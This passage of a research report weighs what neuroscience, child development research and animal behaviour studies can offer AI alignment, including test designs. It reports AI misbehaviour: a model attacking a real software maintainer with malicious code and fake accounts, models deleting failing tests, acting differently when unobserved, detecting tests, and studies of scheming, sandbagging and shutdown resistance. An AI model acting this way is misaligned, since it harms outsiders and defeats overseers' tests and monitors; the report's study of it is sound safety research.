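Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). An engineer could use the predictions as training targets without such an explanation, but would need one to design a reward signal like those Byrnes describes.

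Other funders are mostly interested in capability. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces a separate project with the same name, which will use fMRI to improve models of vision. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador, Fellous and colleagues identify three weaknesses in AI that neuroscience could help to fix: poor handling of the physical world, learning that leaves systems brittle, and wasteful use of energy and data. Only brittleness is clearly also a safety problem. Zador also contributed to the safety roadmap, so the focus on capability probably reflects the field's priorities more than ignorance of how neuroscience could help with safety.

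### Recording from artificial neurons

AI researchers can borrow neuroscientists' methods without collecting new brain data. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how AI models produce their answers, sometimes call their work the neuroscience of artificial networks. They have close equivalents of several standard neuroscience experiments.

A neuroscientist might measure a neuron's tuning curve by showing an animal lines at many angles and plotting how strongly the neuron responds to each. AI researchers ran a similar test on units that seemed to detect curves in an image recognition network, plotting their responses to artificial curves of varying angle and tightness. They then traced how earlier layers fed into these units and wrote a set of connections by hand that reproduced most of the units' behaviour. Rebuilding the circuit was a much stronger test of their explanation than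 the tuning curves, and neuroscientists can't yet do the same in a brain.

Ablation is the equivalent of a lesion. Researchers switch off part of a model and see what it can no longer do. The results can mislead them when several parts do the same job. For the same reason, removing the units involved in an unwanted behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour.

Steering is the AI equivalent of brain stimulation. Researchers push a model's internal activity in a direction that represents some concept. In 2024 Anthropic used steering to make a version of Claude that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers could use it to reduce flattery or false statements, so it is the method borrowed from neuroscience with the most direct use in alignment.

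### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a system that people already understood. They simulated the chip from an early games console, which has about 3,500 transistors, while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They knew every connection and could record everything. No neuroscientist has that access to a mammal's brain.

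When researchers disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game needed. These transistors weren't specialised for *Donkey Kong* or any other game. Each carries out a small step in a general operation, such as adding or storing numbers, and some games happen to depend on steps that others don't use. The tuning curves were also misleading, because some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of a dot on the screen although that wasn't their function. The analyses found plenty of structure but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

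The same mistake is easy to make with an AI model. If switching off a group of units stops a model from lying in a test, those units might represent deception, or they might handle something ordinary that this particular lie required. A developer who treated them as a lie detector could miss every lie that worked differently. Interpretability researchers are more likely than neuroscientists to catch the error because they can repeat the experiment on thousands of other prompts the same day. They could also test a method on a small network they had built by hand, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on the chip.

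### How much can one neuron explain?

During the 2010s, many neuroscientists shifted from studying single neurons to studying patterns of activity across large groups. Interpretability researchers later made the same shift because single units in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The roadmap cites estimates that from 0 to 35% of units respond to just one concept. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. This resembles sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to explain the visual cortex.

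Researchers may have given up on single neurons too soon. Some artificial neurons could seem to do a mix of unrelated jobs because researchers treat them too much like biological ones. A biological neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, but an artificial neuron in many language models can take negative values, and it may do a different job when it does. A researcher expecting a single tuning curve could easily mistake two clear jobs for an incoherent mix. Even so, knowing a neuron's main job doesn't fully explain it, as the microprocessor example shows. Researchers still need to find out how thousands of such neurons combine to produce a decision.

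### Method or vocabulary?

Sparse coding is the strongest case of neuroscience supplying a method, because the mathematics existed before researchers applied it to language models. Tuning curves gave researchers a useful experimental routine, though researchers might well have thought to vary an input and plot the output anyway. The case is weakest for ablation, because engineers have always removed parts to see what breaks, and calling this a lesion adds little.

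AI researchers may not have much left to borrow from neuroscience. Neuroscientists developed many of their methods to get the most out of a few noisy recordings, whereas AI researchers can read every connection and activation exactly. Other methods suit networks with feedback loops, which most language models lack. Mineault and colleagues think that methods from connectomics and the study of dynamical systems deserve more attention, and that neuroscientists may now have more to gain from AI interpretability than they can contribute to it.

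A neuroscientist who changed fields could start on such work at once, since an experiment on a model takes minutes and involves no animals. That also makes the work easy for AI systems to take over. If automated AI researchers arrive in 2027 or 2028, they will probably be able to run ablations and plot tuning curves much faster than people can. People will still need to check whether the resulting explanations are true, so a set of hand-built networks with known answers and traps would remain useful.

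## What can research on child development deliver?

Over decades, developmental psychologists have worked out ways to learn what infants know without being able to ask them, and some of these methods also work on AI models. The larger hope is to learn how children come to care about other people and follow local rules, which they do after far less experience than an AI model gets from its training data. If psychologists could identify which experiences matter and what infants are born with, developers might train AI in a similar way, or at least test it for the same abilities.

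Some early findings encourage this hope. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that infants show concern for others in distress at three months and expect fair treatment between strangers at four months. Some psychologists think such results point to an "innate moral core". Researchers have tried to replicate one of the best-known findings of this kind in a very large study, so it is a good test of how far we can rely on such findings.

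### Do infants prefer a helpful puppet?

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it down. Once the infants had seen this often enough to lose interest, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants had no clear preference when the shape on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, which suggested they had been judging how one character treated another.

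In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may just like bouncing. Hamlin replied in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* that the climber in Scarf's version did not look steadily uphill, so infants may not have understood what it wanted. Other laboratories got mixed results. In one replication attempt, for which Hamlin gave detailed advice, 16 of 32 toddlers reached for the helper.

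ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, then tried to settle the question. Its project *ManyBabies 4* appeared in autumn 2024, 17 years after the original. The journal version is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025).

| | Original study | ManyBabies 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 1 | 37 |
| Ages | 6 and 10 months | 5.5 to 10.5 months |
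| Display | Live puppets | Standard films |
| Infants who saw a climber with a goal | 28 | About 300 |
| Share who chose the helper | 93% | 49% |
| Share who chose the upward pusher of a lifeless object | No clear preference | 56% |

The laboratories tested 1,018 infants but could use results from only 567 across both conditions. With about 300 infants in the main condition, the 95% interval around 49% runs from roughly 44% to 55%. If infants do prefer the helper in these films, the preference is far weaker than the original study suggested.

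### False alarm or the wrong film?

Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who took part in the replication, gives two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The original result, and later results that agreed with it, may have been false positives. Or the preference may be real, and the films may have failed to bring it out, perhaps because they moved too fast. Frank wants to keep both possibilities open. Although many infants took part, the project tested only one set of films. In other multi-laboratory studies, results have varied much more with the procedure than with the people tested.

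Both explanations are uncomfortable. If the second is right, a group of experts that included Hamlin tried to design a display that would produce the effect and failed.

*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis, pools 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, including studies in which characters comfort others or share fairly. On average, 64% of infants preferred the kinder character, with a 95% interval of 61% to 68%. Live shows and films gave different results. The analysts detected no publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, so 64% may be too high. Even if it is accurate, the figure is modest, because it would also result if 28% of infants firmly preferred the kinder character and the rest chose at random.

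The most recent evidence suggests that the ability is real but fragile. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) used a different story, in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. Infants watched recorded shows at home over Zoom and looked longer at the puppet that always helped. The use of film alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failure of ManyBabies 4, though the infants in the newer study were also older and only had to look, not reach. The preference became unreliable when a puppet's behaviour was mixed. Only one of the planned analyses showed a preference for the kinder puppet when one contrary act followed four consistent ones, and none showed it when the contrary act came first.

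Geraci and colleagues showed five-day-old babies two films side by side. In one, a ball helped another by pushing it up a slope, and in the other, a ball hindered another by pushing it down. The babies looked at the helping film for about 46 seconds and the hindering film for 30, and 14 of 18 looked longer at helping. When the pushed ball was lifeless, in the control films, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn about helping, so if this result holds up, it would be evidence for the innate social detector that Byrnes's theory requires. But studies with about 18 babies per group are what caused the trouble in the first place. The team repeated the main condition, and again 14 of 18 babies looked longer at helping. It never repeated the control, because the lead researcher moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

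### What a developer could have built on it

Each infant in these experiments makes one short visit, so the pace of infant development doesn't explain the 17 years. The main difficulty was testing enough infants. If the true preference is 64%, a study of 16 infants has about a one in eight chance of reaching statistical significance. For an 80% chance, it would need about 100 infants in each condition. The ManyBabies laboratories averaged about 15 usable infants each, so seven laboratories could have supplied 100. A replication on that scale fits easily into three years if somebody organises it at the start.

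A developer who had trusted the 2007 paper could have spent those years on the wrong design, for example by building in approval of helpers and expecting the rest of morality to develop from it. A team with three years would not discover the mistake in time. Any infant finding therefore needs to be replicated, preferably with several different displays, before anyone turns it into a training method. ManyBabies 4 might have taught psychologists more if it had spread the same 567 infants across ten films.

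Even a solid result would have been only indirectly relevant to alignment, because infants who reach for the helper show which character they prefer, not whether they would help anyone themselves.

### Recordings from a child's point of view

Some of the slow data collection in developmental research is already done. For SAYCam, three infants wore head cameras for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports a total of 478 hours and notes that most of the speech is caregivers giving simple instructions and descriptions. BabyView, introduced in *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), has sharper video from 31 families. According to BabyView's *Dataset* page, the second release has 1,428 hours. The goal is 4,000, about the number of hours a young child is awake in a year, and the team expects to keep recording through the 2026–27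 academic year.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child in the SAYCam dataset. It learned to match words with video frames by comparing true pairs with mismatched ones. Given a word and four pictures from the child's own recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a separate test with unfamiliar pictures of objects, it was right about 35% of the time. So a simple learning method can pick up some word meanings from part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language.

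Later work makes that success look narrow. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on BabyView and three other collections of similar size. The models then had to match words and sentences to pictures, a task where random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the scores of the model most like Vong's. The middle column shows how well speech or captions fit the picture at that moment, from 0 (no better than random pairs) to 1.

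| Training material | Fit between words and pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% |

Parents often talk about things that are out of view, and the model could learn very little from that. To check that this mismatch between words and images was the cause, Lin and colleagues shuffled some of the captions on the photographs. With half of them shuffled, the score fell only to 64.6%. It was 61.2% with three quarters shuffled and 48.8%, no better than guessing, with all of them shuffled.

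Children learn words from this kind of input, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the models lack something. They suggest several candidates, such as the ability to follow a speaker's gaze or remember what was in view a moment ago. The comparison is a little unfair, because the version of BabyView in the study had 863 hours spread over 31 children, whereas one child is awake for about 8,000 hours between 6 and 30 months and can also touch things and ask for them.

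All this work tests how efficiently a model learns, not whether it has picked up a norm or cares about anyone. Researchers could learn more about values from the recordings themselves, which show parents forbidding things, praising children and telling them to share. A team could use AI to find every such moment and note what the child did next, and finish well before 2029. The children are too young to show much about keeping rules when alone, but the recordings could show how often adults explain a rule rather than just enforce it. Since SAYCam is open only to non-profit institutions, a university would probably have to do this analysis and pass the results to developers.

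### Learning from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge does something similar with text. Since 2023, teams have competed to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Commercial models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times the larger limit. The organisers want more efficient training methods and better models of how people learn, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

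BabyLM's rules resemble a child's learning conditions less than its name suggests. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the words in the first training sets came from sources resembling what children hear. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a model may go through its training words ten times and use any amount of computing. In 2025 the organisers ranked models separately on language skills and on similarity to people. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner on language skills learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese.

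Training on the speech that adults direct at children did not consistently help language models learn grammar in English, French or German. This suggests that copying parts of a human upbringing won't necessarily have the same effect on a model as on a child.

BabyLM, too, is almost entirely about efficiency, and more efficient training would make powerful AI cheaper without making it safer. Its small models could still be useful to alignment researchers for controlled experiments that nobody could run on children. For example, a researcher could train two models on 10 million words each, with the only difference being that one never sees a mention of a rule-breaker getting caught, and test whether one of them predicts that people will break rules when they are alone. The result might not hold for large models, and a model's predictions about characters in a story may differ from its own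 behavior. But the experiment would be quick, and the researcher could repeat it with other differences.

### Tests that don't need children

AI developers can use developmental psychologists' testing methods now. One is to distinguish competence, what somebody is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. An infant may know where a toy is hidden but fail to reach for it because reaching is hard.

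The same confusion happens with AI. Earlier picture tests used words that might not appear in the data of a model trained on one small dataset, so the model could fail for lack of vocabulary even if it was good at linking words to pictures. Lin and colleagues fixed this by drawing both common and rare test words from each model's training data. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind found a similar problem in a comparison of people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, where only the people had been trained on the task. When the prompt included a few examples, the larger models did as well as the people or better.

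A control condition keeps everything the same except the feature that is supposed to matter. The lifeless ball in the newborn experiment and the shuffled captions are both controls. Frank describes another ManyBabies project, on infants' understanding of other minds, that would have looked like a success without its control. In the preliminary analysis, the predicted effect appeared, but an even larger, unpredicted effect appeared in the control condition.

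Testing children with novel items prevents them from answering from memory. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then showed them two. Children who said "wugs" could not have been repeating a plural they had heard. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* describes a similar test for infants too young to talk. The infants saw a character help B before A, and C before B, and then had to anticipate a choice between A and C, which they had never seen together.

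Tests of AI models need this protection more than tests of children do, because the models have probably read the classic experiments and the published answers. In one standard test, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. A leading model of the time still answered "chocolate". That version has now been public for years too, and newer models may well pass it, so testers have to keep inventing others.

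Whole experimental designs can transfer to AI even when the results with infants are unclear. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. They could borrow the design that Woo and colleagues used and show the monitor an agent that acts honestly four times and dishonestly once, either first or last. Developers need to know if the monitor overlooks a late lapse because the agent started well. The test would take a day or two to build.

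### A flawed test and a repaired one

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model follows a rule when nobody is checking. The developer gives it a programming task, tells it not to open a folder called "private", and runs the task 200 times. The model opens the folder in four runs, or 2%, and the developer concludes that the model follows rules.

The model may also have left the folder alone because nothing in it would have helped. Or, since it has read many warnings about private folders, it may be cautious about the word "private" and not be paying attention to the rule. The developer never varied whether anyone was checking, so they can't answer the original question with this test.

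In the repaired test, some files are labeled "dax", an invented word, and the rule is not to open them. One dax file contains a shortcut to finishing the task. The developer first asks the model to sort a list of files into permitted and forbidden. The model gets 99% right, so it understands the rule. The developer then runs the task 200 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | What it checks | Runs in which the model opens a dax file |
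|---|---|---|
| No rule | Whether the shortcut is tempting | 88% |
| A rule about some other label | Whether any extra rule makes the model cautious | 85% |
| The dax rule, and a person will read the log | Obedience under supervision | 3% |
| The dax rule, and nobody will read the log | Obedience when alone | 27% |

The 3% is informative because the model opens the file most of the time when no rule forbids it. The model also breaks the rule more often when it expects no check, by 24 percentage points, give or take about 7. Misunderstanding can't explain this gap, since the rule is the same in both conditions.

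That margin of error covers only this one task. Running the same scenario 200 times has the weakness that Frank saw in ManyBabies 4, where hundreds of infants watched one set of films. Twenty scenarios with ten runs each would take the same number of runs and give a much better idea of how the model behaves in general. The scenarios should differ in their rules and temptations, not just their wording. The developer would also need a way to tell whether the model believed that nobody would read the log.

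## What can research on animal behaviour deliver?

A developer can ask a model whether it believes anyone will read its log, but its answer may not match its behaviour. Ethologists can't question animals, so since the 1930s they have watched them and changed one thing at a time in their surroundings. AI developers can use those methods today, whereas few new animal studies could produce results by 2029.

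### Four answers to "why?"

In 1963 Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of ethology's founders, separated four questions that people conflate when they ask why an animal does something. The last column applies them to an invented AI example.

| Question | A male songbird sings in spring | A coding model deletes a test that its program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what sets it off? | Longer days change his hormones | Repeated failures, or a deadline in the prompt |
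| Development: how did he or it acquire it? | He heard adults sing when he was young | Training gave a reward whenever the remaining tests passed |
| Function: what effect keeps it common? | Song attracts mates and deters rivals | Customers prefer models that report finished work |
| Evolution: what came from predecessors? | Ancestors had a similar vocal organ | The developer trained it partly on an older model's output |

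These answers can all be true. A developer who finds that deadlines trigger the behaviour could remove deadlines from prompts, but training would still reward deleting tests, and some other pressure might trigger the behaviour next.

A behaviour's function is also easy to confuse with its motive. Singing helps a bird reproduce, but the bird need not want offspring. Similarly, a model whose actions bring it more computing power need not want power. Knowing what a behaviour achieves gives researchers a reason to look for a motive, but they still have to test for one.

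Tinbergen's experiments show how to test which feature of a stimulus triggers a behaviour. Male sticklebacks have red bellies in the breeding season and attack other males. Tinbergen reported that they attacked crude dummies with red undersides more than lifelike ones without red, which suggested that colour mattered more than shape. Later researchers got less consistent results, so even a classic experiment of this kind needs repeating.

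### When the simpler explanation is enough

In the late 19th century George Romanes interpreted animals by imagining what he would do in their place, and Conwy Lloyd Morgan objected. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI systems need behavioural tests, gives Morgan's rule, now called Morgan's canon, that behaviour should not be credited to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it learn this by pushing its head through the railings in many places until it happened to lift the latch, but to anyone passing, the behaviour looked like insight.

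A model that deletes a failing test may be trying to deceive its user, but a simpler explanation is that it has learned that deleting tests makes errors disappear. A developer could test these explanations by varying whether the user will see a list of deleted files. If the model is hiding something, it should delete less often when the user will see the list, or try to alter the list, whereas a model that has only learned to make errors disappear should behave the same either way.

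Morgan's canon is harder to apply to language models than to dogs. Morgan could rank trial and error below insight, but it isn't obvious whether copying a deceitful character from a novel is a "lower" process than pursuing a goal. Behaviour with a simpler explanation may also be no safer, since a model that deletes tests out of habit can still ruin a program.

People can also take the canon too far. *Position* cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against treating a lack of evidence for an ability as evidence that it is absent. A developer who can explain an incident without a hidden goal has a reason not to announce one, but still has good reason to take precautions in case one exists.

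### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and Hans could answer other people too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions without knowing the answers, such as by holding up a card they hadn't looked at. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, and right less than a tenth of the time when they didn't. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner, so he must have been relying on something he could see.

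Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened a little when the count reached the answer. He confirmed this by making the movements on purpose, which started and stopped the tapping even when he asked nothing. Most questioners did not know they were moving.

Suppose a developer wants to know if a model will admit to deleting a test, and asks "Did you remove anything you shouldn't have?" after each run in which it did. The model says yes every time. It may be honest, or it may say yes to any question that sounds suspicious. To apply Pfungst's methods, the developer would have a program that has no information about what happened ask a neutrally worded question after every run. The developer could also ask the suspicious question of a model that deleted nothing. If that model says yes too, the question's wording can explain the original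 result.

### Talking apes and scheming models

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, was repeating mistakes that several teams made in the 1970s when trying to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers had no estimate of how often she would produce such a fitting pair of signs by chance.

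Herb Terrace hoped to prove that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, so he recorded every exchange and counted the signs. The videos showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in well-known AI studies. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This showed that a model could underperform on purpose, but a model that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and treated its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with a harmless story, in which researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert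 and then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence of self-preservation.

They also objected that many scenarios were contrived to produce bad behaviour, which was a fair criticism in July 2025. A year later, their own institute, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had an incident that nobody had contrived.

### An incident, then a replay

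In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise, so the obvious explanation was that it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. They stopped the record just before the model acted and edited the summary of earlier work it was relying on, adding up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran each of nine versions 25 times. Separately, they asked the model about the situation.

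After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its permitted limits. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in every run. A mistake about who was real therefore can't fully explain the attacks, because correcting the mistake changed the model's answers but not its actions. The direct prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts about harm: with an added section telling it not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

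Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning about whether the maintainer was real. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Careless reasoning should produce some errors in each direction, so this suggests that the model was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. The researchers think training may have rewarded this bias, but say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

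In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did this much more often. The newer models may be safer, or they may have behaved better because they detected a test. Field ethologists face a similar problem when animals react to being watched, and they wait until the animals ignore them. A developer could instead look for the same behaviour in records of the model's ordinary work, where fewer cues suggest a test.

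The method resembles Tinbergen's, which was to observe behaviour in natural conditions, then change a cue and see whether the behaviour changes. Järviniemi and colleagues don't seem to have got it from him. None of the 16 works they cite is about animal behaviour, and Summerfield's team at the same institute was a different group. Good experimenters can evidently arrive at these methods without reading ethology. Ethologists might still save them time by pointing out a missing control before a study starts, which takes an afternoon and needs no new animal data.

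### Attempts to build a shared science

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) is the most ambitious attempt to connect the fields. Tinbergen's four questions directly inspired it, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). Rahwan and colleagues proposed asking those questions about single machines, groups of machines, and people and machines together. Their examples include trading programs that spread because rival firms copy whatever makes money, and sudden market crashes that no single program was designed to cause. They also noted that the people who study AI systems are mostly those who build them, and rarely have training in behavioural experiments.

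*Machine behaviour* proposed a field of research and reported no new experiments. Its most useful idea for alignment is probably that markets select among AI systems. If customers prefer models that sound confident, developers may copy that trait from one another even though nobody set out to produce it.

A second group turned animal experiments into a video game. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) let researchers build versions of standard laboratory tests from walls, ramps and rewards that stood for food. In the accompanying competition, teams trained agents without knowing the tests in advance. An agent might have to walk around a barrier or remember food that had rolled out of sight. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best agents did much worse than a human child in seven of ten categories. The exceptions were finding food, internal modelling and judging numbers. In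 *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues ran newer agents on 900 tasks.

The 2019 scores are weak evidence about current AI. The tests also have a more lasting limitation for alignment, because they measure what an agent can do, whereas a developer worried about a capable model usually wants to know what it will choose to do.

More recent work studies language models. Voudouris (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argues that tests designed for people can make AI look more or less capable than it is, and that researchers who compare species have long dealt with both errors. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on studying models' behaviour that compares the approach to ethology and covers strategic thinking and moral reasoning.

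*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which dogs chose between two people pointing at different containers, only one of whom had seen where the food was hidden. A dog that follows the informed person may understand who knows what, or may just trust whoever was standing nearest the food. Developers could use the same design to test an AI system that has to decide which of two other agents to believe, varying the agents' seniority, confidence and access to the facts separately.

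So far, this work has produced more arguments and test designs than findings a developer could act on. Over three years, this matters less than it would in a slower field, because researchers can run most of the designs on a current model within a week.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Siberian fox experiment is the closest thing in biology to a programme for making a dangerous animal friendly. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. He wanted to test whether selecting for behaviour alone could reproduce the changes that turned wolves into dogs.

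*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* says that foxes could breed only if they responded to a human experimenter in a friendly way, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. About 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation. *Human Social Evolution* gives a single figure of about 10%, which is roughly consistent. The team also brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

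From the sixth generation, the researchers used a top category, the "elite", for pups that sought out people and licked them like dogs. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and led it after his death, gave these figures in 1999:

| Generation | Share of pups in the elite category |
|---|---|
| 6th | 1.8% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| After about 40 years | 70–80% |

The team allowed the foxes only brief contact with people, so that training could not explain the difference. It also bred a second line for aggression and kept a third without selecting for tameness or aggression. When the researchers moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, the pups behaved like their genetic parents. This is strong evidence that selection had changed inherited behaviour.

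Other changes appeared, including floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and a longer breeding season. Many biologists took these as proof that selecting for tameness produces a whole "domestication syndrome".

Later evidence about the founding foxes cast doubt on that. *The taming of the neural crest* cautioned in 2016 that they were farmed, not wild. *Fear and Foxes* recounts how historical research and DNA then traced their ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for their fur and their ability to reproduce in captivity. According to *Being a Dog*, the Canadian stock had already been selected for docility for more than 50 generations. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that some of the famous bodily traits had existed on the Canadian farms before Belyaev began. Trut's team disputed the comparison. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest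 or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause for the bodily changes.

The dispute weakens the result on behaviour less, because the tame, aggressive and unselected lines all came from farm stock. But the experiment can't show how quickly selection would tame a wild fox, since breeding on farms may already have made the foxes tamer.

The foxes show that strong selection can quickly change the behaviour that people test, but Belyaev's team didn't choose the mechanism behind the change. The tame foxes had much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, so they seem to have become friendlier partly by becoming less afraid. That was fortunate, because a fox that isn't afraid of people has little reason to behave differently when they leave. A model can pass the same kind of test by recognising the test, or by learning to please whoever is watching. Selection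 would favour those models as strongly as the well-meaning ones, so developers can't rely on keeping only the friendliest models to make AI safe.

Tameness in a fox also matters differently from pleasantness in a model. Nobody relies on a tame fox to report bad news or refuse an order, but people may rely on a model to do both, and selecting it for pleasantness might make it worse at them.

Foxes breed once a year, so a new experiment would reach only its third generation by the end of 2029. Trut's team had not yet recorded an elite pup at that stage. The experiment's design is more useful for alignment than the foxes themselves, because a developer could apply it to AI models. The developer could start with one model and train three versions, rewarding friendly behaviour in one, hostile behaviour in another and neither in the third. Researchers who had no part in the training would then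 test all three on tasks where the models appeared to be unobserved. Within weeks, the developer could learn whether the friendly version behaved better only when someone was watching.

### Tracking movement and decoding calls

Animal researchers have also produced new tools, some of them quickly. DeepLabCut, released in 2018, tracks an animal's paws, nose or tail in ordinary video. A researcher marks the body parts in perhaps 200 frames, and the software fine-tunes an image recognition network to find them in the rest. Its developers built it quickly by adapting a program for tracking people, which used a network trained on everyday photographs.

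DeepLabCut has a weak link to alignment, through the other research it speeds up. A laboratory testing Byrnes's ideas about social drives could use it to measure how a mouse approaches a companion without spending weeks scoring video by hand. But the animals would still have to grow up and learn the task, and the theory would still have to prove useful to AI developers. The tool has no obvious use for studying AI models themselves, because their actions are already logged.

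Sound is harder, because recording a call doesn't reveal what it means. The best-known way to find out is to play the call back and watch how animals respond. Around 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya when no predator was present. The monkeys tended to run into trees after leopard calls, look up after eagle calls and look down after snake calls.

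In 2024, seven years after its founding, the non-profit Earth Species Project introduced NatureLM-audio, a model that takes a recording and a written question and produces a written answer. It can identify species, count birds or describe a call, but it does not translate calls. It can sometimes name a species that was absent from its training data.

Project CETI, founded in 2020, studies the clicks of sperm whales near the Caribbean island of Dominica. In 2024 its researchers reported that the whales combine rhythm, tempo and other features in many more ways than biologists had recognised. This result took four years and depended on nearly 9,000 click patterns that another project had been recording since 2005. Nobody yet knows what most of the patterns mean. To find out, researchers would need to play sounds to wild whales and observe their responses, which could take many seasons.

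Neither project was set up for alignment, and even their strongest link to it is weak. Rahwan and colleagues include new languages that machines invent to communicate with each other among the things a science of machine behaviour should study. If AI agents began exchanging messages that people couldn't read, methods for finding structure in unknown signals might help. But a developer could save every message, rerun the exchange with one message changed, and examine the models' internal activity, none of which is possible with a whale. It would therefore make more sense to study the agents directly than to wait for research on sperm whales.

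## Should these fields put tools, datasets or theory first?

Few laboratories can work on tools, datasets and theory all at once, so a group that wants to help with alignment by 2029 has to choose which to put first. The lead times below are rough estimates for a group that already has staff and funding.

| Option | Lead time | Use if left unfinished | Who would use it | Value if AI arrives later |
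|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analyse archives | 3–12 months | Moderate, if the labels and code are clear | People who test AI models, theorists | Moderate, because better software could redo most of it |
| Document and release data | 2–12 months | High, because each finished batch is usable | Other scientists, AI systems that take over research | High |
| Build instruments | 2–5 years, plus time to spread | Low until the instrument works | Other laboratories, and developers only indirectly | Very high |
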